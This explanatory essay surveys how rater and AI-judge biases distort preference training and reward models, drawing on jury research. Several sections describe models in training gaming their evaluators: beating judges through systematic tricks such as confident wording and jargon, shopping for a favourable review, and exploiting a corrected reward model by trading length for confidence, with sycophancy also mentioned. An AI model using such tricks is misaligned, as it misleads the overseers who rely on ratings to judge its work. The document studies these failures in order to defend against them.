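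To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed each judge on a panel to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. One camp always had one more judge than the other, and the camp with the right belief was larger in half of the panels. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while mixed panels used five models and gave each judge a different demographic profile. The judges read a debate, answered individually, and then discussed the question for three rounds.

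| Panel | Right before discussion | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies that had to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three judges, mixed | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven judges, mixed | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The only statistically significant changes were the fall in panels that had to agree and the rise in mixed panels of seven. Larger panels were not reliably better than smaller ones.

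Conformity was a problem in the uniform panels. In panels of three copies, judges who were outvoted after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Outvoted judges were not clearly less likely to change their answer when it was correct. They gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the correct one 18% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In mixed panels of seven, they gave up a correct answer less often (11%) than they switched to one (28%).

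Variety may not have caused the improvement. The mixed panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and profiles, and the instructions to hold wrong beliefs worked less well on them, so their members may have been more accurate to begin with. Still, the results give developers a reason not to treat seven copies of one model as seven independent opinions. Recording the votes of several AI judges before any discussion is also safer than making the judges agree.

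### Who sits on the panel

American lawyers try to influence who sits on a jury by questioning potential jurors and rejecting some. They sometimes pay consultants to predict how each person will lean. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) tested three such consultants on a wrongful dismissal case. The consultants saw only questionnaires mock jurors had filled in beforehand. Their majority opinion correctly predicted 69% of 137 verdicts, and a statistical model trained on other jurors' questionnaires correctly predicted 82%. Always guessing the more common verdict would have been right about 57% of the time.

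This is one case with one set of participants, but it suggests that the choice of jurors can partly decide the outcome before anyone hears the evidence. Developers make a similar choice when they hire raters, sometimes without intending to. When hiring raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI tended to reject applicants who disagreed too often with its own researchers. Such a rule removes careless people, but also people who would have noticed an error the researchers share.

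In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, a way to make the choice explicit. They trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a new item, instead of merging all the labels into one answer. A developer then specifies a jury, for example by saying how many members should come from a group that online abuse often targets, and the system predicts how that jury would vote. The developer can change the jury without collecting the labels again.

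Jury learning suits questions on which reasonable people differ, such as whether a comment is offensive. For questions with a right answer, a developer should choose jurors for their accuracy, and could use the method to give a few specialists more influence than a crowd of lay raters. But the simulated jurors repeat the errors of the people they imitate. They are also models, so a model trained to satisfy them could learn to exploit flaws that the annotators never had.

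Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a different argument for variety. According to Carro and colleagues' description of that work, systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury might limit this kind of judge hacking. In an invented example of such errors, each rater is normally right 70% of the time, but only 30% of the time when an answer uses a trick that works on that rater.

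| Panel of three raters | Correct majority |
|---|---|
| The trick works on nobody | 78% |
| The trick works on one rater | 62% |
| The trick works on two raters | 38% |
| The trick works on all three | 22% |

If all three raters have the same weakness, a model in training needs only one trick to mislead them. If confident wording sways one rater, jargon another and a neat story the third, the majority is still right more often than wrong when the model uses only one of these tricks. But the model can combine them, for example by giving a confident answer full of jargon, so variety among raters makes exploitation harder without ruling it out. Carro and colleagues' debaters never trained against a jury, so their experiments don't show how long the protection would last.

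A developer building such a panel would have to measure which tricks work on which raters, using right and wrong answers that differ in tone, format and the other features described earlier. Hiring people of different ages or from different countries may not be enough, because they can still share a weakness. Mock jurors, judges and lawyers all had trouble telling flawed research from sound research, so a panel with all three might still miss a confound.

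## Limiting what raters see and correcting their labels

Adding raters to a panel doesn't help if they all fall for the same trick, but a developer can remove the trick before the raters see the answer. Judges do something similar when they exclude evidence from a trial instead of ordering jurors to disregard it. Developers have more freedom than judges because they can also rewrite an answer, choose which part raters see first, and adjust the labels after they finish.

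### Blinded experts

Experts may strongly favour the side that hires them. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) cites a comparison of radiologists in asbestos cases. Those working for plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while a supposedly independent panel found them 4.5% of the time. Defence lawyers had hired the panel, so neither figure comes from a neutral source.

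A blinded expert reviews the case without knowing which side asked for the opinion. Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts, one of whom was blinded in some versions. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of the jurors found negligence. A blinded expert seemed more credible to jurors and doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called them. Starting from 46%, that means about 63% would find negligence if the patient's expert was blinded, and about 30% if the doctor's was.

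The researchers wrote a case in which the doctor was negligent, so a blinded expert for the doctor led more jurors to the wrong verdict. Jurors evidently trust blinded experts, but that trust improves verdicts only if blinded experts are right more often than other experts, which the researchers didn't measure. The benefit may also depend on the case. In *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, a blinded expert for the defence made acquittal more likely in a criminal trial, but a blinded expert for the prosecution had no similar effect.

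A developer could blind an AI critic by not telling it which model wrote an answer or which verdict the developer expects. It may be better not to tell raters about the blinding, because a "reviewed blind" note could make them trust the critic's mistakes too.

Blinding also fails if the side that requests an opinion can hide the ones it dislikes. *Blinded Experts*, a Civil Jury Project paper that promotes the procedure, says a lawyer can drop an unfavourable blinded opinion, generally without the other side ever knowing. But the lawyer can't request a second one, and the intermediary who finds the expert certifies that it consulted only one. That limit matters because each extra review gives a faulty answer another chance of approval. If a blind reviewer wrongly approves 20% of faulty answers, a model that gets one review per answer can show an approval for 20% of its faulty answers. If it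 gets five independent reviews and shows only the best, it can do so for 67%.

### Trials in two stages

Jurors often use evidence about one question to answer another. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (Greene, 2009) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered the severity of the plaintiff's injury when deciding whether the defendant was liable, although severity should affect only the damages. Judges sometimes prevent this by splitting the trial, so that jurors decide one question before they hear the evidence on the next.

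*Juror Judgments about Liability and Damages* (Diamond, Saks and Landsman, 1998) tested a split trial on 1,042 adults. In the case, a plasterer claimed that a fireproofing material had damaged his lungs. In the single trial, jurors also learned how much the manufacturer was worth and that it had suppressed early evidence of the danger. Those facts were relevant only to whether the company deserved punishment. In the split trial, jurors learned them only if they had already found the company liable.

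After the single trial, 55.3% of jurors sided with the plaintiff, compared with 42.9% after the split trial. This 12-point difference was slightly larger than the 11-point difference between stronger and weaker versions of the plaintiff's case. The overall rates don't show whether splitting the trial made jurors better at telling the stronger case from the weaker one, so some of the change could be scepticism. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Landsman, Diamond and colleagues, 1998) reports that jurors remembered the evidence and instructions equally accurately in both formats, so the split trial doesn't seem to have worked by being easier to follow.

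Splitting a trial can also have side effects. In *Compensating Plaintiffs and Punishing Defendants*, a split increased punitive awards even though it had nothing to correct, since mock jurors didn't misuse evidence about punishment when they set compensation.

A rating form could also have two stages. The rater would first see only the result, such as the final answer to a physics problem, and judge whether it is correct. They would then see the explanation and formatting and rate those separately. This keeps a persuasive explanation from influencing the judgement of correctness, but it also hides any evidence in the explanation, and such evidence may have helped participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. A developer would need to test whether hiding the explanation removes more persuasion than information.

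### Separate questions and rubrics

Showing raters everything at once and asking about correctness and presentation separately is cheaper, but it seems to offer less protection. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues and by Wu and Aji, crowdworkers still missed some factual errors when they judged accuracy separately.

Rating each quality separately lets the developer decide how much each should count. If raters care too much about polish, the developer can give accuracy more weight when combining the ratings, but this won't fix accuracy ratings that are themselves wrong.

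A rubric divides the judgement further, into specific criteria. Courts have a similar procedure, the special verdict, in which jurors answer questions of fact and the judge uses the answers to decide who wins. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) tested this on 267 people who read about a maid suing a former employer for defamation. He had told another employer that he suspected her of stealing jewellery, which later turned up in his home. Some participants decided directly who should win. Others answered four questions, and the maid won only if all four answers favoured her.

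| Question | Answers favouring the maid |
|---|---|
| Did the employer make a defamatory statement? | 67.6% |
| Did it injure her? | 67.6% |
| Did he act with malice or recklessness? | 49.3% |
| Did he fail to prove that the statement was true? | 83.1% |

The maid won much less often under the special verdict than when people gave a single verdict. The rule for combining the answers explains at least part of this. She couldn't win the case more often than she won on the question about malice, and if the four answers were independent, she would win only 19% of the time. A second experiment, in which 292 people deliberated in groups, also found that the plaintiff won less often with a special verdict. However, Wiggins and Breckler found no such difference in 1990 with a similar case. The case has no agreed right verdict, so the results can't show which form leads to better decisions.

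A rubric can be too strict for the same reason. If an answer has to meet five criteria and a rater judges each one correctly 90% of the time, a faultless answer will pass only 59% of the time. Adding up points avoids this problem, but then good formatting can make up for a fatal error.

Rubric scores also don't reflect any quality the rubric leaves out, and rubrics may distract raters from how the parts of an answer fit together. *Diverging Decisions?* cites a 1992 experiment in which Pennington and Hastie found that mock jurors' judgements matched the evidence less well when they received it item by item than as a story. A rater who checks a proof one line at a time might similarly miss a contradiction between two lines.

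### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Once people lean towards a verdict, they tend to interpret new evidence as support for it. Carlson and Russo found this in mock jurors in 2001, even when instructions warned against it. A rater who reads the model's answer first may therefore look for reasons to accept it.

Giving reasons before deciding can counter the influence of emotion. *Diverging Decisions?* describes a 2018 experiment by Liu in which emotion had much less influence on mock judges who explained their reasoning before they decided. Explaining it afterwards made no difference. Some participants in the defamation case also had to write down support for both sides. Those who did so before their verdict seemed less inclined to favour the maid, while those who did so afterwards decided much as people without the task did. Each group had fewer than about 70 people, so this result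 is only suggestive.

Raters could likewise record their own answer to a question before they see the model's. This only delays when they see the model's answer, and it lets the developer measure persuasion. On questions with known answers, the developer can count how often raters switch to the model's answer from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Carro and colleagues used a similar design to measure whether debates helped.

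Having raters answer a question before they see the model's answer takes time, though, and helps little if they can't attempt the question. A rater who starts with a wrong answer may also defend it against a correct one.

### Rewriting answers in one style

A developer can also have a language model rewrite both answers in the same plain style before raters compare them. If the rewriting completely removes a confident tone, it has the same effect as a warning that leads raters to discount that tone by exactly the right amount, but raters don't have to estimate the amount.

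The developer would then attach the raters' choice to the original answers and train the reward model on those. Confident wording would earn reward only if confident answers tended to have better content.

A rewrite can change more than the style. Bharadwaj and colleagues faced this problem when they rewrote answers to exaggerate features such as jargon. They had the language model rewrite each exaggerated version again to remove the exaggeration, then compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. This way, any changes the model tends to make appeared in both. Rewriting both answers in a pair has the same advantage, but it can't prevent changes of substance. If the model corrects a mistake or drops a qualification, the rater's label applies to the altered answer rather than the original.

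A neutral style also removes useful signals, such as hedges that accurately mark errors. A developer could have the rewriting model state the original answer's confidence in a standard form, but that would bring back a cue that can mislead raters.

### Correcting for length and style

Courts can do little about bias once the jury has decided. A judge can sometimes reduce an excessive award, but can't work out how each juror would have voted without hearing a misleading witness. Developers have thousands of labels in which to look for patterns, so they can try to estimate how raters would have labelled responses if nothing had misled them.

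The usual tool is regression, which estimates how much an answer's reward rises with a feature such as length. The developer then subtracts that amount:

corrected r(A) = r(A) − g · s(A)

Here s(A) is the measured feature, and g is the extra reward for each unit of it. *Reward Bias Substitution* generalizes this by estimating g for several features together, so that g for length measures what length adds when the other features stay the same. Developers can also add the term g · (s(A) − s(B)) inside the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model, so that the model attributes part of each choice to style.

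In an invented example, answer A has 500 words and a reward of 2.0, while answer B has 200 words and a reward of 1.4. If every 100 words add 0.3 to the reward, subtracting the effect of length leaves 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

This correction assumes that two answers to the same prompt that match on every other measured feature are equally good on average, whatever their length. But longer answers may be more complete. If nobody measures completeness, the regression attributes its value to length, and the correction subtracts it. If only half of the 0.3 is bias, the corrected rewards would be 1.25 for A and 1.1 for B, so A would still score higher. We can't tell from preference data alone which correction is right, because raters would make the same choices either way.

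A correction that works on average can also fail on individual prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested a method by Huang and colleagues that fits a curve to the relation between reward and length. Across a set of general prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most advanced reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On school maths problems, all five models favoured longer answers. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlations within each prompt are the ones that affect it.

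Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward model by adding training pairs in which the version of an answer with an exaggerated feature always lost. Reward models then conflicted with the human majority in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%, and performance on a general benchmark held up. This method makes an even stronger assumption about style, since it trains the reward model to treat the exaggerated version as always worse.

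### Giving suspect labels less weight

Style corrections treat all raters' choices alike, although a rater who prefers the longer answer may have a good reason. Horter and colleagues instead have an AI model judge each label separately. It estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and this sets the rationality parameter for that label:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

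The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply β falls. A label with a low β has little influence on the reward model. D depends on the answer the rater chose, so a label from a rater who avoids a common mistake keeps nearly full weight.

Horter and colleagues illustrate the method with the Linda problem. People read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which is the same mistake as thinking that wind and rain together are more likely than rain. If three out of four raters make this mistake and β is fixed at 1, the reward model scores the wrong answer 1.1 points above the right one, because logistic(1.1) is 75%.

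Suppose k = 10, θ = 0.5, and the AI model assigns D = 0.8 to each of the wrong choices and D = 0.2 to the right one. The wrong choices then get a β of 0.05 and the right one gets 0.95. The scores that minimise the total penalty now put the right answer 2.6 points ahead. If the AI model had mistakenly assigned 0.8 to the right choice and 0.2 to the wrong ones, the wrong answer's lead would have grown from 1.1 to 4.9 points.

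In their main test, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 cognitive biases. They made the biased labels themselves instead of collecting them from raters. The table shows how often language models answered correctly after training on different mixtures. The untrained model was right 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct label | β fixed at 1 | Adjusted β |
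|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method works only where the AI model can recognise the bias. With three biased labels for each correct one, adjusting β raised accuracy by more than 80 points on the 21 biases that the AI model detected more than 85% of the time. On the four biases where its detection was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also needed 20 examples of each bias with known answers, to find where the AI model's judgements were systematically backwards and reverse those judgements.

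We learn more from these results about the AI model than about how to extract information from biased raters. When three-quarters of the labels favour the wrong answer, the information that reverses them has to come from outside the labels. A developer with such a good detector might do equally well by asking it for the right answer and not hiring raters. Detection may also be harder in practice, because these questions were designed to expose known biases. A persuasive wrong answer about chemistry may contain no recognisable fallacy, and the AI model may score it as highly as the rater did.

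### Filtering raters and auditing their work

Developers can also remove raters who contradict themselves. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to nearly the same request in different words. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

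The filter raised the average harm rating, because the more consistent half of raters gave ratings 13 points higher on average. The inconsistent raters may have been too lenient. But someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may also favour strict raters whether or not they are accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

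Consistency checks also miss errors that a person makes every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". A rater who is always misled by confident wording would also pass these checks.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing the conditions in which raters work. They suggest that people under sustained stress, perhaps from also screening distressing material, may start to reward different answers, such as more emotionally validating ones. Suppose 45% of raters normally choose the more comforting of two answers, but 70% do so under stress. If a quarter of the labels come from stressed raters, 51% of all labels will favor the comforting answer. Filtering out unusual raters wouldn't fix this if the whole team worked under the same conditions.

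This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label unsafe material, not from people who rank answers. To test the idea, researchers would need records that preference datasets usually lack, including what raters had seen earlier, how long they had worked and when they took breaks.

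### When a correction creates another bias

The main objection to correcting a single bias is that training may exploit another one instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* explains how this can happen. Features of an answer tend to occur together, and training reinforces whichever ones still raise the score. For example, a penalty on length also rewards confidence, because hedges make an answer longer. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, leaving it out raises the score by about 0.72 points.

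The researchers tested this by training a small language model against a recent reward model, with and without such a penalty. They ran each version four times.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer is stated more confidently than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
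| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. A developer who checked only those two measures would have called the correction a success. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

A shift from length to confidence may not explain the whole decline. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and shorter answers may have given the model less room to work out the right one. Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but penalising length could favour it in others. In 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

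Developers can miss these effects because they often test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, whereas training produces new ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated from a fixed collection can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the score uses each answer's true quality. In the proof, the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same, but the correction succeeds when one language model is trained and fails when another is.

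To find out what a correction did, a developer has to optimise a language model against the reward model with the correction and again without it, then compare the answers. There are four main outcomes.

| | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Improvement with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

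The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the drop appeared only when the researchers retested the methods. Another 12 found that quality rose after optimisation but didn't measure the other biases they would need to rule out. The remaining 13 didn't measure quality after optimisation.

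A joint correction would estimate and remove the effects of several features at once. It would still need testing on the answers a model produces after optimisation. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two starting models. Developers should also check whether the correction has changed the overall scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but halves the strength of optimisation, so answers might improve only because the model has exploited the reward less.

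The developer also needs a measure of true quality that doesn't come from the reward model or the possibly biased raters. Questions with known answers can provide one for factual accuracy, but such a measure is much harder to get for advice or long reports. Training might still exploit a feature that nobody tracked, such as the number of citations, so someone would have to read the new answers and look for patterns that weren't in the old ones.
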